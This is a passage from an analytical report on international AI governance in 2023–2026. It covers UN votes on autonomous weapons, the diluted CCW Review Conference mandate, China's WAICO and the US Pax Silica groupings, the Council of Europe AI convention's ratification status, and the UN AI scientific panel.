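| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | Against in the full Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
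| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163 in favour | – | – |

Support in the full Assembly rose from 152 to 166 after the first year, mostly because more states took part in the vote. The first vote took place on 22 December, and the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) records 26 states as not voting. Support in the First Committee has changed little. CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* gives the earlier count of 164. Support fell to 156 in 2025 and was back at 163 in 2026, as Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reported.

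Changes in individual states' votes are more informative. The United States supported the first resolution, while Russia, India, Belarus and Mali opposed it, according to Jiji Press' *国連、「AI兵器」で初の総会決議 議論加速へ、152カ国賛成* (2023). India abstained the following year, and by 2025 it neither opposed nor abstained. China abstained in all three years. The United States changed its position the most, joining the objectors in 2025, the first year of votes under the Trump administration, as United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* shows.

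Another group moved in the opposite direction. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Resolution 79/L.77 adopted by the General Assembly on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists 15 states that abstained in 2024, including Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine. A year later, only Poland of these six still abstained. The wording of the resolution had changed, so this is weak evidence that the states' views changed.

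A vote on a whole resolution also hides disagreement about its parts. In 2025 some states asked for separate votes on single paragraphs. One paragraph of the autonomous weapons text got 138 votes in favour, 5 against and 14 abstentions, but 164 states then voted for the full text. Some of the gap is due to delegations that skipped the separate votes, but twice as many states abstained on the paragraph as on the full text.

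### Votes and military practice

Votes and endorsements show which positions governments will take in public, and they can quickly reveal a change of policy, as the American votes do. But they are poor evidence of what armed forces build or use. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. Four months later the United States voted for a resolution that expressed concern about autonomous weapons. The vote was compatible with the programme because the resolution prohibited nothing.

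A vote against a text can also be misleading. In 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand that humans keep control over nuclear command systems that use AI. Britain, France and the United States voted against, although all three had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They may have objected to the resolution's references to disarmament or to its wider scope. Their votes do not show that they had let machines make those decisions.

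Whether a state endorses a conference text is not a reliable sign of its position on military AI. Ukraine and Türkiye, which both make large numbers of military drones, abstained on the 2024 resolution but endorsed the principles in A Coruña. Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand, which want a binding treaty, are not on the list of states that endorsed those principles. A government may therefore be missing from such a list because it found the text too strict, too weak or not worth the effort.

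Observers would need other evidence to judge practice, such as weapons purchases, military manuals and investigations of strikes. Even this evidence may not be conclusive, because a remotely piloted drone can look identical to one that picks its own target, and a software update can turn the first into the second. Activists say that armed forces have already used drones that can strike independently in a few cases, but that such use is not yet widespread, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

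### How the Review Conference dropped the word "negotiate"

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on a treaty. In September an expert group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on a text defining autonomous weapons. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced that 128 countries had agreed to it, and AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the agreement as a first step towards treaty talks. The convention's Seventh Review Conference, in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, was to decide whether to begin those talks.

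*UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reported that Guterres asked the delegates from more than 120 states for "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the conference launch negotiations. A clear majority supported a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year.

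In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) tracks how the drafts changed. He works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. Some of the sessions were closed, so his account of who objected to what depends partly on what delegates told him, but the wording of the drafts is easier to check.

| Stage | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
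| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to codify existing law |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

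By the last stage, the text no longer specified whether the result would be binding. Russia still rejected the word "negotiate" and, reportedly, the reference to prohibitions. Delegates had heard that Russian representatives had no instructions to accept any negotiations. Løvold also blames the United States for weakening the drafts, while the Associated Press reports that campaigners blame Russia for most of the obstruction.

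The conference therefore decided to spend two more years working on a possible agreement, with 2028 as the target, but did not commit to negotiating a treaty. A future meeting could still turn the outcome into a binding protocol, but any party could block that as well. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and admitted that others might see the glass as half empty.

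This is what the take-it-or-leave-it model predicts under a consensus rule, where the most reluctant participant sets the limit. The model leaves out that the supporters of a treaty also had a veto that night in Geneva. They could have rejected the weak mandate, as supporters of the cluster munitions ban rejected a weak agreement in 2011. But the cluster munitions group already had a treaty of its own to protect. The majority in 2026 had no other forum ready and would have been left with no talks scheduled, so it accepted two more years of them.

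### Who is isolated?

Six states opposed the 2025 resolution and 164 supported it, so the six were isolated in the vote. They included Israel and two of the strongest military powers, the United States and Russia. Their isolation matters to the extent that they need something from the majority on this subject. So far they don't need much, since none of them requires the Assembly's permission to build an autonomous weapon.

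A Coruña shows the imbalance more clearly. If the delegates who spoke to Reuters were right, some governments withheld their support from Spain because relations with Washington were uncertain. In that case, Spain lost some partners because of the American refusal, and there is no sign that the United States lost any. Spain still gathered 45 endorsements and has suffered no visible loss of influence since, so this doesn't amount to isolation. But an influential enough state can make a conference look less successful just by staying out.

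The United States and China can also talk directly to each other. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), the former White House official Ryan Hass noted that Trump and Xi had agreed to resume an official dialogue on AI. Hass called the Biden administration's one attempt at such a dialogue "shambolic", because the two sides came with different expectations. His colleague David Edelman expected the two countries' talks to stay at the forefront of the global discussion, since both countries have the most to gain and lose. The option of direct talks makes a middle power's conference less necessary to both governments.

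But those talks are a poor substitute on this subject. Hass thought the talks' most pressing subject was the use of AI in cyberattacks. Edelman also named the danger of terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, but called it "a pretty tall order" for Trump and Xi to discuss something so sensitive. Limits on the two countries' own weapons would probably be even harder. Russia, the most persistent objector in Geneva, is not part of the dialogue.

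Owning the leading weapons also does not fully explain which states object. Belarus and Burundi have objected without owning them, while China owns them and has abstained every time. Britain, France, Germany and South Korea have advanced armed forces and endorsed the A Coruña text. Capable drones are cheaper than frontier models and many more countries make them, so more states are pivotal in military AI, and a group without the United States, Russia and China would still have weapons of its own to restrain.

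### Whether to leave the CCW

Løvold concludes that states that want rules will now have to seek them outside the convention. They could hold their own treaty conference, as Canada and Norway did, or ask the General Assembly to call one, as supporters of the nuclear weapons ban did. Either way, they could decide by majority. Morse and Keohane's work on rival institutions also suggests that a split is likely when someone with a veto stops the established body from adapting, which fairly describes the Review Conference.

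Supporters of leaving can argue that a treaty would settle what counts as enough human control, bind the many drone makers that joined, and give companies and banks a reason to avoid the banned weapons elsewhere. A weapon is also easier to ban before armies have built their plans around it, and two more years of discussion may use up most of that advantage. The treaty would put some pressure on states that stayed out, although, judging by the landmine ban, this works mainly where they have other reasons for restraint.

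Those who would stay can answer that rules for war matter most for the states likely to fight. Suppose the members of a strict treaty own a fifth of all autonomous weapons, and the treaty prevents half of the unlawful harm their weapons would do. If harm is proportional to the number of weapons, the treaty prevents a tenth of the total. A weaker rule that every state accepted would prevent twice as much harm if it prevented only a fifth of the total. The states that feel most threatened are also the most likely to stay out of a strict treaty or leave it later, as withdrawals from the landmine ban have shown.

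By this arithmetic, consensus is the better option only if the agreed text changes what armies do, and the new mandate doesn't guarantee that. After the September report and the November conference, it looks optimistic to expect a rule that prevents a fifth of the harm. Russia would have to accept in 2028 a kind of commitment that it would not agree to negotiate in 2026.

Supporters of a separate treaty may have fewer votes than the resolutions suggest. The 164 states that supported the 2025 text were asking the CCW to finish its work, so nobody knows how many would vote to bypass it, particularly if the United States pressed them not to. The nuclear weapons ban began with 113 votes. Austria and its partners could test their support by putting a resolution to negotiate a separate treaty to the Assembly before 2028, without leaving the CCW. A large majority would give them the alternative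 they lacked in Geneva.

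## Membership organisations led by China and the United States

A government that endorses a summit declaration takes on no lasting obligation to the host. China and the United States have each tried to build longer-lasting groups that other states can join. China has the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with a founding treaty and a headquarters in Shanghai. The United States has Pax Silica, which works on supply chains for chips and minerals, and a separate AI Opportunity Statement. The leader of such a group could reserve benefits for its members, which helps to hold a group together in the coalition models. But so far states have been free to join both Chinese-led and US-led groups, and at least one has.

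### Who joined in Shanghai

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation in July 2025 to make AI development and governance more "open, inclusive and equitable", in the words of China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Twenty-nine states signed the agreement on 16 July 2026. Fudan University records that Dominica followed on 30 July and seven more states the next day. The total was 38 a month after the founding, according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*.

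The table shows the 37 members listed in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China.

| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, including Russia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
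| Africa | Algeria, Senegal, Ethiopia, Kenya, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Zambia, Mozambique, Lesotho, South Africa | Sudan, Togo, Tanzania |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

The members include Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, large democracies that also work closely with Western governments, so membership extends beyond China's allies. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 members have nearly half the world's territory and population, but China accounts for more than a third of that population. It is also the only member whose developers work close to the frontier of AI.

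The United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Thailand, the Philippines and every member of the European Union stayed out of WAICO. In *WAICO emerges*, Hárs (2026) suggests that the European Union did so because it has its own AI law and an approach based on human rights, India because it distrusts an organisation that includes Pakistan, and the Philippines because it has a territorial dispute with China. Hárs can't explain Thailand's absence, given its very good relations with Beijing.

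Hárs also thinks that Ethiopia and Kenya had little choice, because they owe China so much for infrastructure. Angola has borrowed more from China than any other African country but is not on SESEC's list, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. He infers his explanations from each country's general relations with China rather than citing reasons that its government gave. Oman is the only Gulf monarchy on the list. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have sought large supplies of American chips and may have stayed out to protect those supplies.

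### What members agree to

Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, examined the agreement article by article. The agreement's stated purposes are to make AI available to all, expand international cooperation, narrow the gap between countries in access to AI, and address the risks together. The organisation deals only with civilian AI, so it stays out of the disputes over autonomous weapons.

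The organisation is meant to help train people, support open-source software, coordinate national strategies and technical standards, and match members that need AI products or services with members that can supply them. Any state may apply to join, and the council decides on applications.

The council makes the decisions, and a secretariat carries them out. The council elects a chair each year, with regard to fair regional representation, so China does not hold the chair by right, though it does host the headquarters. If Chinese officials fill much of the secretariat, they will probably prepare the drafts and know most about what other members would accept. Tallberg found that much of a chair's advantage comes from drafting and from this kind of knowledge.

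Members pay annual contributions based on the Universal Postal Union's classes, and the council can take a country's wealth into account. It can also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals, provided that this doesn't distort the organisation's aims. These rules should keep membership cheap for poor states, but they could also leave the organisation dependent on China and Chinese companies for anything expensive, as few other members have much to spend on AI. A member must give at least a year's notice before leaving and pay what it owes.

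None of these duties affects how a member's developers build or test AI, so China could ratify the agreement without cancelling any training runs. The agreement is much weaker than a scholar's proposal on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, for an organisation of the same name. The proposed organisation, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would have had authority to harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance.

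Magliveras thinks WAICO might still produce binding principles later, without a new treaty. This seems optimistic, because WAICO's functions are to align, coordinate and build consensus, and governments that want a council to legislate for them normally give it that power explicitly.

WAICO could help with safety even without such a power. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the think tank CEIAS, points to studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to trick into ignoring their safeguards than comparable Western ones. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), she suggests that WAICO could encourage stricter testing of models that many of its members will use anyway, though it has no programme to do so yet.

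### How many votes carry a decision

The council first tries to reach a consensus. If it cannot reach one "after every effort has been exhausted", two thirds of the members present and voting can adopt a decision. At least two thirds of all members have to attend. No state, including China, has a veto.

At least 20 of the 29 members must attend to meet the two-thirds requirement. If exactly 20 attend and all of them vote, a two-thirds majority is 14 votes. Magliveras gives 13, but 13 out of 20 is 65 per cent, just short of two thirds.

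| Members | Needed for a meeting | Votes needed if only that many attend and all vote | Votes needed if every member attends and votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

When attendance is poor, 18 of the 38 members (47 per cent) can pass a decision. At the United Nations, members that abstain do not count as "present and voting". If WAICO adopts the same practice and eight of 26 attending members abstain, 12 votes would be enough, less than a third of the membership.

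If all 38 members attend, 13 can block a decision by voting against it. They could also block it by staying away, because the remaining 25 would be too few for the council to meet. China would therefore need 12 partners to block a decision. It would probably find them easily while it pays for much of the work, but the rule gives Brazil or Indonesia as much formal power as China.

The two-thirds voting rule serves small members better than a consensus rule would, because no large member can block the training budget alone. It would work less well for an agreement on limits, because a leading AI state would be unlikely to accept limits that two thirds of the other members could tighten against its will. This may be one reason the agreement contains no limits.

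### Whether the agreement is in force

The agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force. China's legislature approved it in early November 2026, and by mid-November China was the only member known to have ratified, so the agreement was almost certainly not yet in force. A legislature's approval is also a domestic step, and a state normally has to deliver a formal document to the treaty's depositary before its ratification counts towards the three.

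On 9 November Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, still described WAICO as being set up and said China would keep working to bring it into operation, according to the state news agency report *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026). The Next Web had reported in August that the organisation was setting up its secretariat in Shanghai. Staff can start work before a treaty takes effect, but the council meant to direct them does not formally exist until then.

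WAICO's minimum of three members is unusually low for an organisation open to the whole world. In the coalition models, a high minimum protects states that would lose by restraining themselves before others did. WAICO's members accept no such restraint, so they don't need that protection, and a low minimum lets China start the organisation quickly.

Magliveras worries about the organisation starting with only three members. Two would be enough for a meeting, and he thinks one vote could then carry a decision. That would be true only if the other member abstained, since if both voted they would have to agree. He is still right to worry, because China and one partner could adopt the rules of procedure and the first budget before Brazil or South Africa had ratified. The other two members could also meet without China, at least on paper. States that care about the rules have a reason to ratify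 early, because the important choices may otherwise be made without them.

### The American groups

Pax Silica began in December 2025 with seven founders: Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. None of them is on SESEC's list of WAICO members. By the time WAICO had 38 members, 25 states had signed the Pax Silica declaration.

The two totals are not directly comparable because China accepted almost any state that wanted to join, while the United States began with countries that matter to the production or use of advanced technology. South Korea makes memory chips, and Japan makes many of the materials and machines that chip factories need. A group of seven such states could slow down an AI developer by withholding what it needs. WAICO's members other than China could hardly do that, however many more of them signed.

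Thirty-five countries signed the AI Opportunity Statement in June 2026, the same month as the G7 summit in Évian, where governments discussed giving "trusted partners" access to American models. Such access is the closest equivalent in AI to the members-only benefits in Nordhaus's climate club. The US government decides who gets it, Chinese models are only a partial substitute, and a country that depends on it would lose a lot if it were cut off.

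But discussing access does not guarantee it. Allies had already seen, from the American order that made Anthropic suspend two models that same month, that Washington could cut off their access even when it had no dispute with them. A government deciding whether to build its hospitals' software on an American model would want a firmer promise than being listed as a partner.

### A letter that stayed in draft

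After the Shanghai signing, the State Department drafted a letter asking the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement to avoid "duplicative initiatives". "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," officials wrote. The Next Web, which described the draft, reports that it was undated, named neither China nor WAICO, and had still not been sent a month after the signing. The officials almost certainly had WAICO in mind, but a draft shows only what some of them were considering, and the department may have held it back because others disagreed.

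Duplication is a weak objection because teaching officials in Shanghai does not duplicate a chip supply chain. Washington could object more convincingly that shared technology might leak, or that its partners would adopt Chinese technical standards. Saying so openly would have meant naming China, and some of the recipients would have resented the choice.

The number of WAICO members is weak evidence of whether American pressure worked. Guo put the total at 38 in November, the same as in August, so no state had visibly left. The total had also stopped growing, after nine states joined in the first month. Pressure from Washington may be the reason, or the states that were keen to join may already have done so. The Chinese figure is also a count of founding members, and may leave out any state that joins later.

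A member that wants to stay on good terms with the United States can delay ratification for years rather than leave. It doesn't have to explain the delay, and it still appears on China's list of founders. If a state also belongs to an American group, its ratification would be much better evidence of where it stands than its signature is.

### What each side can withhold

Much of what China offers can't serve as a members-only benefit, because outsiders can get it too.

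| Benefit | Main supplier | Can the supplier keep it from outsiders? |
|---|---|---|
| Training places | China | Yes, but China has offered them to developing countries in general |
| Open models | Chinese companies | No, once they are public |
| Help in matching buyers with suppliers | WAICO | Yes, when it starts |
| Advanced chips | United States and partners | Yes, through export licences |
| Closed frontier models | American companies | Yes, if the government orders it |

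China has promised 5,000 training places, according to state media. Blablová reports that President Xi Jinping has also announced seminars, cooperation centres with other regions and a weather warning system that uses AI. She thinks WAICO mostly groups together things that China was already doing with individual countries. If so, those countries would have received much of the help without signing, and their membership is little evidence of what WAICO adds.

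Chinese companies' open models are probably more attractive than the training. The developer of an open model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download, adapt and run it. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, writes in the CEIAS collection that Xi wants such models to become the global default, especially in poorer countries, where price matters more than a slightly higher benchmark score. According to The Next Web, users downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models three billion times in six months. Google's Gemma had 418 million downloads in 2026 and Meta's Llama 227 million.

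These figures exaggerate China's lead. Automated systems can download the same model many times, and the strongest American models don't appear in the count because nobody can download them. Downloading a model also doesn't commit the user to anything. A ministry in the Philippines can run Qwen as easily as one in Laos, although only Laos is a member of WAICO.

García Herrero also doubts that the companies can keep releasing models that anyone can run for free. A developer can't charge much for such a model, and competition among Chinese laboratories has already reduced their profits. China's most popular contribution may therefore depend on companies that earn very little from it.

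The organisation could also keep its members through shared technical standards. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from an association of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists the harmonisation of such standards among WAICO's main functions. A country that builds its public services on Chinese models and trains its engineers to use them would find it hard to switch later. Blablová expects Chinese norms to spread through equipment and software more than through documents. The difficulty of switching would tie the country to Chinese technology even if it left the organisation.

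### Why a state might join both

Kazakhstan belongs to both the China-led group, WAICO, and the US-led one. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the Shanghai conference that WAICO could become a leading institution for global AI. Kazakhstan borders China and Russia, and has minerals that the United States and its partners want. Belonging to both groups gives it two possible sources of technology, and neither group has asked it to give anything up.

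Suppose a country gets a net benefit of 3 from joining WAICO and 5 from joining the American-led groups. It will join both and gain 8. If the United States makes it choose, it will leave WAICO, because 5 is more than 3. Now suppose the country thinks there is an even chance that the United States will cut off its access anyway. The expected benefit of American membership falls to 2.5. The country would still join both if it could, but if forced to choose it would pick WAICO.

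An ultimatum should therefore work on countries that trust American supplies and drive away those that don't. Blablová thinks rapid changes in American policy, including restrictions on foreign access to Anthropic's models, have made China look like a more predictable partner. If governments share that view, the United States would do better to make access reliable before asking countries to choose.

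The threat of expulsion is also least credible against the countries whose expulsion would matter most. Washington would lose little by expelling a country that contributes nothing to the supply chain, but it would also gain little. Expelling Kazakhstan would hurt China's organisation more, but it would put the supply of Kazakh minerals at risk.

China has less reason to make countries choose between the two groups. Outsiders can already use its open models, so a country expelled from WAICO would lose little, and demanding exclusive membership might drive away some of the 38 countries. Such a demand would also be awkward because China argued in a July 2026 position paper that every country has a right to choose its own path in digital technology, and a government that joins both groups is exercising that right.

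So membership has not kept states out of the rival camp. It may still help China at the United Nations, where Blablová suggests the members could become a standing group of supporters for Chinese positions. A good test would be whether they vote with China more often after joining than before. Comparing them with non-members would show very little, because the states that joined were already friendlier to China.

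### How the two sides explain their groups

Beijing presents WAICO as a remedy for an unfair system. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily (经济日报), argued that AI rules lag behind the technology, that governance is badly fragmented, and that developing countries have far too little say. The last complaint is reasonable, since most of these countries have had little influence over the texts that others wrote. The complaint about fragmentation is odd, because China has responded to it by founding another organisation.

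Chinese commentators say the American approach is an attempt to divide the world. Li Yong of the China Society for World Trade Organization Studies accused Washington of "drawing a digital curtain" to split the market in two. The draft letter is some evidence for his claim, though China also gains from having members who buy its technology.

The US government considers technology and trusted supply chains a better basis for partnership than new international bodies, and American officials have said repeatedly that they reject global governance of AI. This position is consistent with inviting countries into Pax Silica, a group for industrial cooperation whose members do not have to accept international regulation. It is less consistent with objecting to WAICO, which also does not yet regulate anything.

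Critics of WAICO worry about what it will teach. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, argues in the CEIAS collection that training officials and setting standards gradually shape what people accept as good practice. He expects members to adopt China's idea of sovereignty, under which the state controls information, and then promote it in more influential forums. He acknowledges that China's leadership is still more an aspiration than a reality. No one can check his forecast until the organisation starts work.

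The United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing. Xinhua quotes him calling WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi launched in 2023, while Hárs notes that he did not explicitly endorse the organisation. The two accounts are consistent, because Guterres was describing where WAICO came from. He also called for every nation to have a seat at the table, which is compatible with WAICO but could equally be an argument for the United Nations.

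### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In May 2026 the United States and China announced bilateral talks on guardrails for AI. The talks could make WAICO and Pax Silica less important for setting limits on frontier models. Such limits need the consent of both countries, but WAICO does not include the United States and Pax Silica does not include China. The two governments could also reach an agreement without a vote by other states, such as Kazakhstan or Singapore.

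China and the United States might need help to make a deal restricting large training runs work. A company barred from such a run at home could try to rent a data centre abroad. Pax Silica members that supply chips or the machines to make them could help prevent this, and WAICO could ask its members to report such projects. Neither group has such a task today. Under the Shanghai agreement, WAICO would probably need a council decision to take one on, and some members would ask why they should police a deal they had no part in making.

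Most members joined for training, trade and cheap access to models, and the talks are no substitute for these. Two governments discussing dangerous capabilities will not train engineers in Lesotho or find a buyer for Zambian copper. Members would therefore have much the same reasons to stay even if the dialogue succeeded.

The talks could also make it easier or harder for countries to belong to both groups. If relations improve, Washington has less reason to send anything like the draft letter, and countries such as Kazakhstan can keep dealing with both sides. If the talks collapse, both governments may look for supporters and press other countries harder to choose a side. The United States can apply more pressure because it can withhold chips and its best models. China can tell the same countries that they are free to keep both memberships, and it gives up almost nothing by doing so.

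## The United Nations process and the Council of Europe treaty

WAICO and Pax Silica each have a leading government, so a state that joins either group also strengthens the government that leads it. The Council of Europe and the United Nations instead call meetings in their own name. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, has written a treaty on AI. The UN has set up a scientific panel and a yearly discussion among governments.

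When an international organisation convenes the talks, no single government has to show its voters a success on the closing day, and none is embarrassed if few states sign. The organisation's staff can also wait years for ratifications. But no government has much at stake in getting a strong text.

### What the treaty requires

All 46 members of the Council of Europe helped draft the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, according to Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first ever international legally binding AI*. So did the European Union and 11 non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Mexico. China and Russia did not take part. The Council adopted the text on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius that September.

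The convention covers AI systems from design to decommissioning, as CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) explains. Parties must ensure that their public authorities use AI in ways that respect human rights and don't undermine elections or courts. They need measures on transparency, discrimination and privacy, and a way for people to complain when an AI system has seriously affected their rights. They must also keep assessing risks and consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. Each party reports to a conference of the parties within two years of joining, but the conference cannot impose fines.

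A party does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, although those activities must still comply with international law. The convention does not cover national defence. It also does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights. It would therefore usually not cover a company training an unreleased frontier model, yet a limit on training would have to apply at that stage.

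The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a party only has to address the risks in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It can apply the convention's principles and obligations to them or take other appropriate measures, and it must declare which it will do. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records three such declarations.

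| Party | What it will do about private companies |
|---|---|
| Norway | Apply the convention's principles and obligations to them |
| European Union | Apply the principles and obligations through its AI Act |
| Ukraine | Take "other appropriate measures", which it does not specify |

According to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, the advocacy group behind the CAIDP page, has urged governments to commit to covering companies fully. Norway's declaration comes closest to that. Ukraine's might lead to strict rules or to very little, and its text doesn't show which.

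### What the concessions to Washington bought

According to press accounts, the United States led a group of states that wanted the treaty to cover only public bodies, while the European Commission wanted it to cover companies as well. The compromise let parties choose between two ways of dealing with companies. Early in 2023 the drafting moved into a group open only to potential parties, reportedly because the United States did not want outsiders to see its positions. Data Phoenix counts 68 representatives of civil society, industry and other organisations as closely involved in the treaty, but if the press accounts are right, they were absent from much of the drafting.

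The national security exclusion is harder to attribute to the United States, because European governments wanted similar protection. The European Union's AI Act also excludes military and national security uses.

The compromise persuaded the United States to sign the treaty in Vilnius on the first day, together with Britain, Israel, the European Union and six smaller European states, according to ArtDependence's *Council of Europe opens first ever Global Treaty on AI for Signature* (2024). But the United States has not ratified it, and the administration that took office four months after the signing rejects global governance of AI.

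The treaty's rules on governments did not depend on American membership. Norway, for example, can control how its own welfare office uses AI whatever the United States does. American membership would have mattered most for the rules on companies, since most frontier developers are American. But the negotiators gave the United States the most latitude on those rules, and so gave up much of what its membership could have added.

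The compromise may still have been worth making. Britain, Canada, Japan and Israel also signed, and some of them might have refused a treaty that applied every duty to companies. The treaty's flexibility has not stopped Norway from going further. This resembles Gilligan's answer to the conflict between depth and breadth, in which states accept different levels of obligation under one agreement. But Britain, Canada, Japan and Israel have not yet ratified the treaty.

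### One ratification out of five

The treaty is not in force, because it needs five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe (Wahl, 2025, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). The Dutch Treaty Database lists 21 signatories, most recently Albania on 15 June 2026, and one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May.

Some websites report otherwise. An update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) gives 1 November 2025 as the date of entry into force and names Britain, France and Norway among the states that had ratified. The treaty database shows that Britain and Norway have only signed, and it does not list France.

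The European Union is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five the treaty needs but not towards the three that must come from Council members. None of the EU's 27 member states has signed separately, so those three will probably have to come from the 15 Council members that have signed, which include Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Georgia, another of the 15, has also joined WAICO.

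The treaty could enter into force with the European Union, Andorra, Liechtenstein, San Marino and Uruguay as its only parties, because the rule counts ratifications regardless of whether the parties have AI developers. The conference of the parties would then start, and other states could join it later.

The European Union has gained the most so far. When it signed, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced that its AI Act "goes global", as Eunews reported. The Union plans to meet its treaty duties concerning companies through that law, which it had already passed, so ratifying required little new of it. The treaty may still change what other states do if they join, but so far no other state has accepted those duties.

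### A panel and a dialogue that cannot bind anyone

In September 2024, the UN's member states agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance as part of a wider agreement on digital technology. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that Spain and Costa Rica then led months of negotiations on the details. The General Assembly adopted the result by consensus on 26 August 2025.

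The United States did not ask for a vote on AI that day, although at the same meeting it cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can create legal duties. The Assembly's resolutions are recommendations, except on internal matters such as the UN budget, and it can't give a new body powers it lacks. Both mandates are also narrow. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise existing research in an annual report. The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year to discuss governance, as Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched* describes. It does not cover military uses of AI.

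The Dialogue's co-chairs publish a summary in their own name rather than negotiate a declaration, so no government can block the text and none has to endorse it. This avoids the all-night bargaining over single words that weakened the mandate on autonomous weapons, but a government that dislikes the summary can ignore it.

The Assembly's president appoints the co-chairs. El Salvador and Estonia held the posts in 2026, and South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis will hold them in 2027. Co-chairs have less to gain than the host of a summit because they don't hold an investment fair or have a declaration named after their capital. They also have fewer resources. The Estonian co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, thanked a small team for 249 days of work on a two-day meeting.

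### The vote on 40 names

In February 2026 the Assembly had to appoint the panel members proposed by the secretary-general, and this time the United States asked for a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour and 2 against, with 2 abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

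Seventy-two of the 193 members did not take part in the vote. Some may have wanted to avoid offending Washington, but states miss votes for many reasons, and the count does not show which applied. The abstentions are also easy to misread. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because Russia had nominated an expert who, Ukraine said, had close links to Russian state institutions.

Governments that supported the panel disagreed about its work. China wanted it to treat capacity-building as a core issue. Britain wanted its members to publish rules on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements. The European Union and its partners stressed independence. CSIS sees a wider division between many Western governments, which favour a process led by experts, and many developing countries, which insist that states should shape it.

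### The American case against global governance

The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, not on technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

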